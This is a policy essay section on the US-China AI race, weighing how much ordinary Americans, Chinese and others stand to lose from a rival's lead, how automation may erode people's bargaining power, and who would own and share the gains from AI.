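A rival's victory would matter most to ordinary people if the winner could choose how they were governed. Germany after 1945 is the clearest example. The United States, Britain and France occupied the west, and the Soviet Union occupied the east. People with the same language, history and recent defeat lived for four decades under different systems. West Germans became much richer than East Germans and could vote their governments out. Some three million people left East Germany for the West before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. By 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers in a population of about 16 million.

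This is strong evidence for premise 3 if a Chinese lead in AI would amount to an occupation. An American would then have good reason to fear a Chinese victory much more than an American one. But the victors of 1945 had armies in Germany, while a country with better AI might gain only more exports and more influence over other governments.

The Soviet Union suffered a milder form of defeat in the Cold War. It broke up in 1991, but nobody occupied it. Poles and Estonians gained freedom and, after some hard years, much higher incomes. In Russia, men's life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994 as the economy and public services collapsed. The causes included heavy drinking and the Russian government's own policies, so the deaths were not a direct result of American victory. But even a Chinese worker who dislikes his government could reasonably fear its collapse.

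Defeat might also help some of the losing country's residents. A Uyghur family could benefit if American pressure forced Beijing to close its detention system, or if the Party had to compete with a freer and more successful rival. But an American lead alone might only delay automated repression in China.

### People in other countries

Democracy protects people from their own government more reliably than from a foreign one. During the Cold War, Soviet tanks crushed a popular uprising in Hungary in 1956. The United States, a democracy, also helped overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, where people had no vote in American elections.

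People may also benefit from a foreign democracy's aid without being able to rely on it. American aid has paid for HIV treatment that saved millions of lives, mostly in Africa, and China has no health aid programme of similar size. In 2025 the Trump administration shut down the main American aid agency. A study in *The Lancet* that year projected that the cuts, if they lasted, would lead to more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. Such projections depend on how far other donors and governments fill the gap. Even so, a change in American policy can matter more to a patient in Kenya than the difference between the American and Chinese political systems.

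The United States and China have both used access to technology and trade to put pressure on others. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries, including Kenya, India and Poland, could import. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before it took effect, and promoted chip sales abroad instead. That year, China required licences for exports of the rare-earth magnets that electric motors need, and some European car-parts factories had to stop production. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, told *Le Monde* in 2025 that American sanctions against him had closed his accounts with companies such as Amazon. A person who depended on American AI for work could lose access to it in the same way.

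Access to Chinese models is often harder to take back, because many Chinese companies publish their best models with open weights. A company in Nairobi that downloads one can keep running it even if relations with Beijing worsen. American developers have released open-weight models too, but they usually keep their most capable ones on their own servers. Restricting access this way, as with Claude Mythos Preview, protects people everywhere from hackers, but it also lets an American company decide who can defend themselves first. The Chinese advantage may not last, since developers can stop publishing new models whenever they or their government choose.

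Companies also sell surveillance technology abroad. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms became about three times as likely to start exporting after they won a police contract in an area with recent unrest. Not all of these exports were surveillance tools, but a Chinese lead in AI could make such tools cheaper for other autocracies. A 2025 Associated Press investigation found that American companies, including IBM, had helped design and build China's own surveillance system.

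Opinion abroad does not clearly favor either the United States or China. In Gallup's worldwide surveys, more people disapprove than approve of American leadership, and also of Chinese leadership. People may dislike a government without expecting its AI to harm them, so these ratings are only a rough guide to what they have at stake. But the ratings do make it hard to claim that the rest of the world sees an American victory as its own.

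### Speed or safety

Surveys of Americans show more support for caution than talk of a race would suggest. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

That question did not mention China. A 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, raised the rivalry more directly. *Time* reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the careful option involved keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which made it easy to support. A better question would be whether people would accept a year's delay if it gave China an even chance of taking the lead.

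The results also do not show how much Americans think they would lose if China took the lead. Some may choose safety because a Chinese lead seems harmless to them, or because an AI disaster seems much worse. Others may think the United States can be careful and still win. The polls do show that the public is not demanding speed regardless of the risks. People in China cannot answer such questions as freely, so their views are harder to know.

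### How much each group stands to lose

All the evidence on political systems comes from times when rulers needed people to work, pay taxes and keep order. If AI ends that need, democratic protections might weaken too. The gap between the systems could grow if American courts and elections held while the Party stopped fearing unrest, or shrink if neither government had to listen to its citizens any more. Past studies cannot show which is more likely.

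We can still set rough bounds on enmity, the share of a good outcome's value that a person loses if the rival wins. For Americans, it depends mostly on how much influence a Chinese lead would give China inside the United States. The table uses invented numbers for the nurse in Ohio, with a safe American victory worth 100 to her.

| Result of a Chinese lead | Her loss | Chance in a lasting contest | Chance if China could dominate all rivals |
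|---|---|---|---|
| Little changes at home | 5 | 85% | 30% |
| Repeated cyberattacks and economic pressure | 25 | 14% | 40% |
| Her government has to obey Beijing | 80 | 1% | 30% |

The nurse's enmity is about 0.1 in the lasting contest and about 0.35 if China could dominate. The first figure is well below the threshold of 0.33 at which racing became worthwhile in the earlier example, and the second is slightly above it. The exact numbers mean little, but the difference between them is large because subjection to Beijing would be so much worse than the other results. An American who thinks a Chinese lead would probably bring subjection has good reason to fear it, much more than one who expects Chinese cars, chatbots and more hacking. If an American victory would also leave a few people in control, the nurse would lose less if America did not win.

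Most people in China probably have low enmity towards an American victory. They would keep much the same government unless defeat led to war or collapse, and a Chinese victory would strengthen the state that watches them. Some would lose national pride or a job at an AI company if America won. People whom the Party persecutes might even prefer an American victory, which would make their enmity negative. For everyone else, the main reason to estimate higher enmity is the risk of a collapse like Russia's in the 1990s, though racing could make such a collapse either more or less likely.

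Among people in other countries, the Taiwanese have the most reason to fear a Chinese lead, since Beijing claims their island and has not ruled out taking it by force. People in Japan, South Korea and the Philippines have similar but weaker reasons. Opponents of a government that buys Chinese surveillance tools may also have much to lose. For most people in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, it seems to matter little which country wins, and either could be better for them, depending on which sells them cheaper technology and interferes less in their politics. They therefore have the least to gain from a race, but would suffer as much as anyone from a war or a loss of control over AI, both of which a race makes more likely.

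## Do ordinary people keep their bargaining power?

Competition between states has sometimes improved ordinary people's lives, because rulers who wanted to win needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers. During the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, the British army turned away many volunteers as unfit, and officials worried about how such men would fare against a stronger enemy. In 1906 Parliament let local councils provide school meals, and in 1907 it required medical inspections in schools. If an AI race worked the same way, the nurse in Ohio might gain from the rivalry, whoever won.

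States began to replace mercenaries with conscripts in the late 18th century, according to a working paper by Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017). To make people willing to fight, governing elites provided public goods, took less for themselves and encouraged a shared national identity.

People have the bargaining power to win such concessions when a ruler needs their cooperation and cannot easily force them to give it. Slave owners in the American South depended on their workers but paid them nothing, because they could use force to stop them from leaving.

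### Soldiers and taxes on the rich

*Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) compiles the top income tax rates of 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. Before 1914 these rates never exceeded 10%, Kenneth Scheve says in Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. The First World War pushed these rates higher in countries that raised mass armies. The top American rate, for example, rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918.

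Scheve and Stasavage tracked each country in five-year steps and accounted for changes that affected all countries at once. They estimated that a mass war raised the top tax rate by about 17 percentage points, or 15 points with a second method that accounted for each country's previous tax rate. They found no sign that giving all men the vote or high inequality raised taxes on the rich. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), their earlier study of inheritance taxes, also found strong evidence for the effect of mass war and little for the effect of the vote.

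They attribute the pattern to ideas of fairness. When the state sends poor men to fight, people think the rich should contribute too. In April 1917 Canada's finance minister still rejected an income tax. The government announced conscription in May, trade unions demanded the "conscription of wealth", and the government introduced an income tax bill in July. In Britain, total taxes on an income of £100 rose from 5.4% in 1913 to 9.9% in 1918, while those on an income of £10,000 rose from 8% to 42.5%.

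Scheve and Stasavage argue that the cost of war alone doesn't explain why governments taxed the rich, because the countries most desperate for money were not the ones that taxed them most. Taxes also rose just as much in Britain and the United States, where the destruction was limited, as in France, which suggests that the increase didn't depend on the wars weakening the rich by destroying their property.

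Other researchers doubt that conscripts' demands were enough to raise taxes on the rich. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, argue that the rich resist higher taxes in wartime because they expect the war to cost them part of their wealth, and that mass war raises their taxes only when they lack the economic resources to prevent it. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, points out that comparisons between countries cannot isolate the mechanism. Most of the evidence also comes from the two world wars, when much else changed.

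Elections may have mattered after all, when combined with war. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's models, a mass war raised the top tax rate by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and only about 1 point in countries without them. Their other model showed a smaller difference that could be due to chance. If the first model is right, the need for soldiers gave people grounds to demand more from the rich, and elections helped them get it.

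### Why mass armies came and went

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) studies 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and argues that railways made mass armies possible. Before railways, armies had to bring their food by wagon or take it from the land they crossed, so an army of millions would soon have starved. France first made major use of railways in war in 1859. After that, great powers' wartime armies were about 2 million men larger on average, and the share of the population in uniform more than doubled.

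Britain offers a useful check, because trains can supply armies on land but not navies at sea. Between the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War, its navy grew by a little over 150% and its army by more than 1,200%. Railways had also spread before most great powers adopted universal conscription, under which the rich could no longer pay someone else to serve.

Precision weapons then made mass armies less useful. After 1970 the share of the population in uniform during wars fell back to roughly what it had been before 1859. Onorato and colleagues are more cautious about this result because great powers have fought few wars since 1970. Nuclear weapons probably also contributed. Scheve told Stanford News that he expects countries to fight future wars with drones and professional soldiers, and that they should therefore not expect the high top tax rates of the post-war decades to return.

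Ordinary people in rich countries lost much of their military bargaining power half a century ago. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973. Its top income tax rate fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988, and is now 37%. But Americans kept their votes, and social spending in the average OECD country rose from about 15% of GDP in 1980 to about 21% in 2022. The end of mass armies may have weakened support for taxing the rich heavily, but it did not end the welfare state. This is only partly encouraging, because governments still needed people as workers and taxpayers.

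### Votes and the fear of revolution

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that 19th-century elites gave poorer men the vote to avoid revolution. Promising them money would not have worked, because everyone knew the elite could break the promise once the danger had passed.

In an invented example, workers are organised well enough to overthrow the government in only one year out of ten. A revolution would win them 4 a year, or 40 over a decade. In the year they could revolt, the elite can offer them 10, but it has no reason to pay anything in the other nine, so the workers gain more by revolting. If the elite gives them the vote instead, they can tax the rich 5 a year, or 50 over the decade, so they accept.

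Acemoglu and Robinson support their theory with the history of several countries. Riots preceded Britain's Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted reform to prevent revolution. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the idea in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), using European data from 1820 to 1938. They found that governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in other countries.

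Fear of revolution cannot explain every extension of the vote. Benjamin Disraeli, who steered Britain's second Reform Act through the House of Commons in 1867, also wanted to defeat the Liberals. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 after a petition campaign, with no threat of revolution.

*Reforming to Survive* (Rasmussen and Knutsen, 2022) examines how the Russian Revolution of 1917 affected social policy elsewhere. It covers Norway in detail, partly because the country stayed neutral in the First World War, so its reforms cannot have been a reward for fighting. Norwegian employers and conservative politicians had resisted an eight-hour working day for years. Radicals took over the Labour Party in 1918 and in 1919 brought it into Comintern, the international communist organisation based in Moscow. Parliament passed the eight-hour day unanimously that same year. According to *Bolshevik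 Origins of Social Policies*, also by Rasmussen and Knutsen, the head of the main employers' federation admitted that the federation would have to give up some of its old principles. The conservative minister of social affairs later described old-age pensions as "policy aimed at the preservation of society".

To see whether other countries followed the same pattern, Rasmussen and Knutsen used invitations to Comintern's first meeting as a sign of where elites had most to fear. In data on 105 countries up to 1925, an invitation to a country's radicals was associated with a legal working week about 10.8 hours shorter. The difference was still 10 hours after they accounted for the share of the population in the armed forces. They found no comparable effect when they repeated the analysis as if the invitations had been sent in earlier years.

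The measured effect may overstate the change in hours people actually worked, because *Reforming to Survive* counts a country with no legal limit as having a 72-hour week. A first law setting a 48-hour limit therefore appears as a 24-hour cut, even if many people already worked less. Most of the invitations went to Europe, and in one demanding test the effect was not statistically significant outside Europe. An invitation is also only a rough guide to what a country's elite believed.

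When the fear faded in Norway around 1923, the reforms that parliament had already passed and put into effect survived, but politicians dropped the ones they had only promised, such as a plan for the public to take over companies.

A rival state mattered here because its example and support made revolution at home seem possible. Later, the Cold War gave both camps a reason to offer generous social policies, according to research that Rasmussen and Knutsen cite. The United States also wanted to look good abroad. In 1952 its government told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination was helping Soviet propaganda, and the court ruled against segregated schools two years later.

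Rivalry has also done ordinary people great harm. The First World War may have led to fairer taxes, but it killed around 10 million soldiers. The American government also used wartime law to imprison the socialist leader Eugene Debs for a 1918 speech against the war.

### States that live on oil

If rulers share wealth because they need people, rulers who can do without their people's work should share less. Oil states offer a test of this, because oil fields need few workers and their revenue can pay for a government that barely taxes wages.

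Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross found that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for income and for whether a country was in the Middle East. He found evidence that governments used oil money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces. People in oil states were also less likely to move into jobs that help them organise.

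Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached a different conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that many oil states would have been undemocratic even without oil, so comparing them with other countries is misleading. They followed individual countries, some from as early as 1800, as they came to depend more on oil or minerals. On the whole, they found that this dependence did not make countries less democratic, and some results suggested that it made them more democratic.

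Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. When governments took over the industry, rulers gained an income that did not depend on taxpayers. If this is right, the harm depends on who receives the money and whether citizens already have power over them.

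When Norway found a large oil field in 1969, it already had stable democratic institutions, and women had been able to vote since 1913. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and has put the government's oil income into a public fund since the 1990s. By 2025 the fund was worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend no more than about 3% of it a year. Most of the national budget still comes from ordinary taxes, so the government has always needed its taxpayers.

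In 1976 voters in Alaska changed the state's constitution to put at least a quarter of its oil royalties into a permanent fund. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and has paid each resident a yearly dividend since 1982. When oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend to about half the amount set by the usual formula. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the cut in 2017, because the constitution protects the money saved in the fund but does not guarantee the dividend. Alaskans still receive a dividend every year, but they have to argue with their politicians over its size.

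Some rulers share oil money even though they don't face elections. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia did not need his subjects' taxes, but he had reason to fear their anger during the Arab Spring of 2011, when protests brought down the governments of Tunisia and Egypt. That year he announced about $130 billion in new spending on wages, housing and other benefits.

### How AGI differs from oil

Drago and Laine base their "intelligence curse" on the experience of oil states. But even the richest oil state needs people to guard its palaces, run its ministries and staff its hospitals. It often hires foreigners, who have little say but can still leave. AGI with capable robots could do those jobs as well as bring in the state's money, so a ruler who had them would depend on the public less than any ruler funded by oil.

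Oil is also easier to tax than AI. Norway could take most of the profits because an oil field cannot move abroad. Data centres and power stations are hard to move once built, but an AI company can put its next data centre in another country or shift its profits there.

Other differences favour ordinary people. Many oil states were poor and had weak institutions when they began earning oil money, whereas the leading American AI companies operate in a rich country with a long history of elections. AGI could also create far more wealth than oil and lower the price of most goods, so even a small share might pay for a comfortable life. But the government would still need a reason to give people that share.

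### When strength no longer depends on people

Rivalry would still push governments to become stronger after AGI, but they would do it differently. In 1906 a government that wanted a stronger army had some reason to feed schoolchildren. A government whose army consisted of drones would get more strength from chips, factories and power stations, and might see school meals as an expense that its rival could avoid.

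The table shows how AGI could affect each source of bargaining power if it could do nearly all the work people do, including physical work.

| What rulers have needed from people | What people gained | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Military service | Higher taxes on the rich, public services | Drones and robots |
| Work | Wages, shorter hours | AI systems and robots |
| Taxes on wages | Schools, courts and a say over spending | Taxes on AI companies, or ownership of them |
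| Peace at home | Welfare, the vote | Surveillance and automated police |
| Votes | Pensions, health care | Nothing, as long as elections decide who governs |

The sources of bargaining power in the last two rows could outlast the others, since people can still riot or vote when nobody wants to employ them. But the threat of unrest is useful only while giving in costs less than using force. Suppose a government can prevent an uprising by spending 20 on benefits or 50 on soldiers and police. It will choose the benefits. If surveillance and drones reduce the cost of force to 10, it will choose force unless laws or its leaders' consciences prevent it. Beraja and colleagues found that unrest in China already leads local police to buy more facial recognition.

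Votes are the most secure protection, but they depend on the people who enforce the result. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the vote is worth more than a promise because it is hard to take back. AI-enabled coups could make taking it back easier.

American democracy has let officials take votes away on a large scale before. Black men in the South had a constitutional right to vote from 1870. After federal troops stopped protecting that right in 1877, southern states gradually removed it through violence, taxes on voting and literacy tests. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. In 1903 the Supreme Court refused to help Black voters in a similar case from Alabama. Black men lost the vote even though they had a constitutional right to it and the southern economy still depended on them. But they were a minority nationally, and it would be much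 harder to take the vote away from most of the population.

Even after automation, rivalry between the United States and China might still benefit ordinary people. If both countries wanted the support of others, each would have a reason to show that its people lived well. Americans who lost their jobs to AI might ask why Chinese courts did more to protect workers. Such comparisons would give people some influence as long as governments cared what others thought of them, though a state with a decisive strategic advantage would have less need to care.

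### What might protect people during the change

The table assumes AGI can already do nearly everything, but most people's fate may depend on what happens before then. Democracies already have the protections Krier relies on, law and the vote, so their governments don't have to grant people new powers, which Britain's elite did have to do in 1832.

Gradual automation could even strengthen some workers' bargaining power for a time. When machines do most of a job, the people who do the rest can stop all of it. In October 2024, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days and won a 62% pay rise over six years. Their new contract also restricts the use of automated machinery. But this kind of power does little for people whom AI has already replaced, and it gives employers another reason to automate the remaining tasks.

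Rulers also need political stability while the economy changes. Anthropic calls this "resilience" and lists it as one of four fronts in the competition between the United States and China. It expects a country that can stay united and make good policy during the transition to have a critical advantage. If so, an American government that wanted to beat China would have a selfish reason to help people who lost their jobs, since mass protests could block data centres or bring down the government.

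This is the nearest equivalent to the old exchange between rulers and soldiers, but Anthropic does not develop the idea or say how a country should achieve stability. A government could do it by sharing the gains from AI or by watching and controlling the population. Control is harder in a democracy as long as its checks hold. The need for stability also matters most during the transition. Once a government could keep the economy and the army running whatever the public did, it would lose much of its reason to keep sharing the gains.

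Laws passed while ordinary people still have bargaining power could outlast that power if they were hard to repeal. Norwegian workers kept the eight-hour day because parliament had made it law before the fear of revolution faded. The savings in Alaska's oil fund are safer than the dividend it pays residents because voters put only the savings in the constitution. Workers in a democracy can try to get similar guarantees about income, ownership and the use of automated police, but a promise to share the gains after winning the AI race would be easy to drop.

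The speed of AI development determines how long ordinary people have to use their bargaining power. Suppose ten years would normally pass between the first large layoffs and an economy that hardly needs workers. Americans would vote in five congressional elections during that time. If a race cut the period to five years, they would vote in only two or three.

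## Who owns the gains, and does the race prevent sharing them?

If AI did most of the work, the money employers now pay in wages would go to the owners of the AI companies, the chips and the power stations. The nurse in Ohio could live well on that income if she owned enough of these assets, but most people own very little.

### Who holds the shares

The richest 1% of American households held 50.2% of household-owned company shares and mutual funds in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). Shares are more concentrated than wealth in general. CBS News' *Wealth inequality in America just hit its widest gap* reports that the richest 1% held 31.7% of all American wealth that quarter. In early 2026, the poorer half of households held 1.1% of the shares, and the next 40% held 11.6%, down from 21.2% in 2002. That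 left about 87% for the richest tenth.

Suppose AI raised the value of these holdings by $1 trillion and each group kept the same share of the total. The United States has about 134 million households. On average, a household in the top 1% would gain about $375,000 and one in the bottom half about $160.

These figures leave out shares held through workplace pensions, so the nurse may own more than they show. Ordinary savers also increasingly own AI shares through index funds, which buy the shares of every company on a list. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that, by the end of the year, such funds would buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic sold in November. Savers share the losses too, and stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according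 to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

### A claim on profits and a say in decisions

A share usually gives its owner part of a company's profits and a vote on its decisions. Several of the largest AI companies have separated these two rights.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. It sold them at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, and they closed that day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Members of the public can now buy a claim on Anthropic's profits, but they cannot outvote its founders.

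Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 10% of the company. Through Founder LLC, they also hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder questions. Ordinary shareholders together have the other 49.9%, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four founders can decide how to cast that share's votes. The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

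Under this arrangement, founders and trustees who took safety seriously could delay a profitable model without fear that shareholders would remove them. But neither shareholders nor the public could remove founders and trustees who used their power badly.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's best-known decision-maker, owns no shares in the company. According to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*, he turned down a stake and now regrets it, while the company's president, Greg Brockman, has one worth nearly $30 billion. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of the business, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Altman is one of the eight members of the foundation's own board.

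A board's formal control of a company can fail, as it did when OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, other investors and the company's own staff, many of whom held valuable shares, campaigned for his return, and he was back within five days. Two of the three directors who had fired him and then faced this campaign resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The staff won because OpenAI was worth little without them, but a future board could ignore its staff if AI could do their jobs.

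| Developer | Who has large claims on the profits | Who has the last word inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its founders, Amazon, Google and other shareholders | The founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft (about a quarter each in October 2025), other investors and staff | The foundation's board |
| Google | Shareholders of its parent, Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold just over half the votes |
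| Meta | Its shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, who has about 60% of the votes and 13% of the shares |
| xAI | Shareholders of SpaceX, which bought it in 2026 | Elon Musk |
| Alibaba | Its shareholders | A partnership of senior managers, which can nominate most of the directors |
| DeepSeek | Mainly its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Liang Wenfeng |

In China the Communist Party can overrule any of these owners. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes the Doubao chatbot, and received one of its three board seats. The stake earns little profit, but the seat gives the state a say in decisions. The delivery driver in Chengdu has no vote over the company or the Party, while the nurse in Ohio has no say at Meta but can vote for a Congress that could regulate it.

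### What competition gives users

People who own no AI shares can still gain from falling prices. Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index* tracked the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. The price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI compared prices on six tests and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the level.

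A lower price per token does not always mean a lower price per task, because newer models often generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. Suppose an old model cost $10 per million tokens and used 1,000 tokens to answer a question, while a new one costs $2 per million but uses 20,000. The price per token has fallen by 80%, but the price of an answer has risen from 1 cent to 4 cents.

The same work has become much cheaper to do with AI, but customers who always want the best model may not pay less. ARC Prize, which runs a test of visual puzzles, estimated that an early version of OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 per puzzle in late 2024. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro did slightly better for $11.64. Yet *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that some software companies' AI bills were growing because they were using newer models for longer and harder jobs.

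Competition still pushes prices down. OpenAI recently cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors it might cut them again, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Some low prices might depend on investors accepting losses. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, so charging about 3% more would have covered it if customers had bought just as much.

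Open-weight models limit what developers can charge, since any company with the hardware can offer them. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. A year earlier, it had estimated a lag of about a year, using different measures. Xiaomi's open-weight model was still behind Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

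If the lag stays short, AI developers may find it hard to keep large profits. Much of the money could then go to the owners of chips and data centres. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Competition between AI companies would do little to spread that income if only a few firms could supply the hardware.

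Cheap AI also does little to replace a lost wage. A clerk who earns $45,000 a year might spend $15,000 on rent and $30,000 on everything else. If AI halves the price of everything except housing, he saves $15,000 a year. If he also loses his job to AI, he still needs $30,000 a year and has no wage to cover it. The translator in Nairobi faces the same problem, because the cheap translation that benefits her customers also takes away her work.

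Using a product also does not give people a say in how its maker behaves. A ChatGPT user can switch to another chatbot, which gives OpenAI a reason to please its customers, but she cannot vote on whether the company should sell its models to the army. An open-weight model gives her more independence, but owning a copy would not help her stop a government that used AI to police protests.

### A public fund

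One way to give everyone a share is for the state to own part of the AI companies. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that AI companies pay the US government a 50% levy in shares. He argued that AI developers had built their models from the work of writers, artists and other people, who should therefore share in the wealth. President Trump also showed interest in a fund and promised that "the public will become very rich", according to Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

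How rich Americans would become depends on the AI companies' profits. The table is for a hypothetical fund that owns half of the leading American AI companies and divides its whole share of their profits equally among 340 million Americans.

| Companies' combined yearly profit | Payment per American |
|---|---|
| $4 billion | $6 |
| $200 billion | about $290 |
| $2 trillion | about $2,900 |
| $13.6 trillion | $20,000 |

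The first row is close to Anthropic's annualized operating profit for the second quarter of 2026. The last row would require profits of more than 40% of today's American GDP. A fund could therefore replace most people's wages only if AI made the economy much larger or AI companies took a very large share of it.

The fund could also sell some of its shares instead of waiting for profits. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, and OpenAI was worth $1.25 trillion in November, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). A half stake in each company would be worth about $4,000 per American. If the fund spent 3% of that each year, as Norway aims to do with its oil fund, each person would receive about $120.

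Some economists object that the US government runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow to buy shares. A levy paid in shares, like the one Sanders proposed, avoids this problem. Zuckerman raises the more serious objection that a fund could protect AI companies from regulation and competition. A government that enforced a costly safety rule would lower the value of its fund, and voters might lose part of their dividend. The fund could reduce this conflict by selling AI shares and, like Norway's fund, investing in thousands of other companies, but Americans would then gain less if AI profits soared.

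Shares would not necessarily give the public control. Anthropic's founders could outvote the fund even if it owned all of the company's ordinary shares. For the public to have control, Congress would have to give the fund special votes or board seats, and the party in power might then use them to direct the companies for its own ends.

### Wealth taxes and promises

A wealth tax, like the one Basu proposes, takes a percentage of large fortunes each year, whether or not their owners sell anything. The founders of Anthropic had shares worth nearly $150 billion when it listed, so a 2% tax on them would raise about $3 billion a year, or $9 per American. The richest 0.1% of American households together held $13.3 trillion of shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). The same 2% tax on those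 holdings would raise about $270 billion a year, or nearly $800 per American.

The strongest objection to such taxes is that governments have struggled to keep them. Twelve OECD countries taxed personal wealth in 1990, but only four did in 2017. Rich people can move abroad or hide assets, although moving helps Americans less because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. AI shares are also hard to value. On the day of its listing, Anthropic's shares traded as high as $115 before closing at $97.17, so the tax bill would have depended on when that day the shares were valued.

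Even a heavy wealth tax might not spread control. The special vote held by Anthropic's founders does not depend on how many ordinary shares they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. They could sell nearly all of those shares to pay the tax and still win most shareholder votes.

Companies could also promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, as *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) describes. Suppose a company agrees to give away 20% of any yearly profit above 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion. If it made a profit of $2 trillion, it would owe $160 billion, or about $20 for each person on Earth. The promise costs the company nothing unless it becomes far richer than any company has ever been, so it should be easier to make now than later. It could also reach people outside the United States and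 China, whom a national fund would leave out.

It is hard to make a company that rich keep its word. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit. Its restructuring in October 2025 replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares, which have no limit on returns. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company and will get more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*, so it could still benefit from a windfall.

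Charities that own AI shares may also be slow to pass on the gains. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and that it gave about $41 million in grants that year. That is about $1 for every $4,000 it held. The comparison is a little unfair because the foundation had received its new stake only two months earlier and could not easily sell it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity. If they do, they will give away far more than a 2% wealth tax would collect from them in a decade, but donors rather than voters will choose who benefits.

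### Public and international development

Governments could instead build advanced AI themselves and decide together how to use it. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a possible model. Its member states pay for it jointly, and each has one vote on its council. An AI laboratory run this way could give member countries access to its models and a say in decisions about them, including countries that could never afford a laboratory of their own.

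A public laboratory might concentrate power further, because a government that owned the most capable AI would also command an army and police. An international laboratory would be harder for a single leader to capture, but rivals would have to trust each other enough to join. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own or manage the world's dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. An arms race blocks an international laboratory more directly than it blocks the other proposals, since each country would have to share technology it now wants to keep from its rival.

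### How companies have used the race

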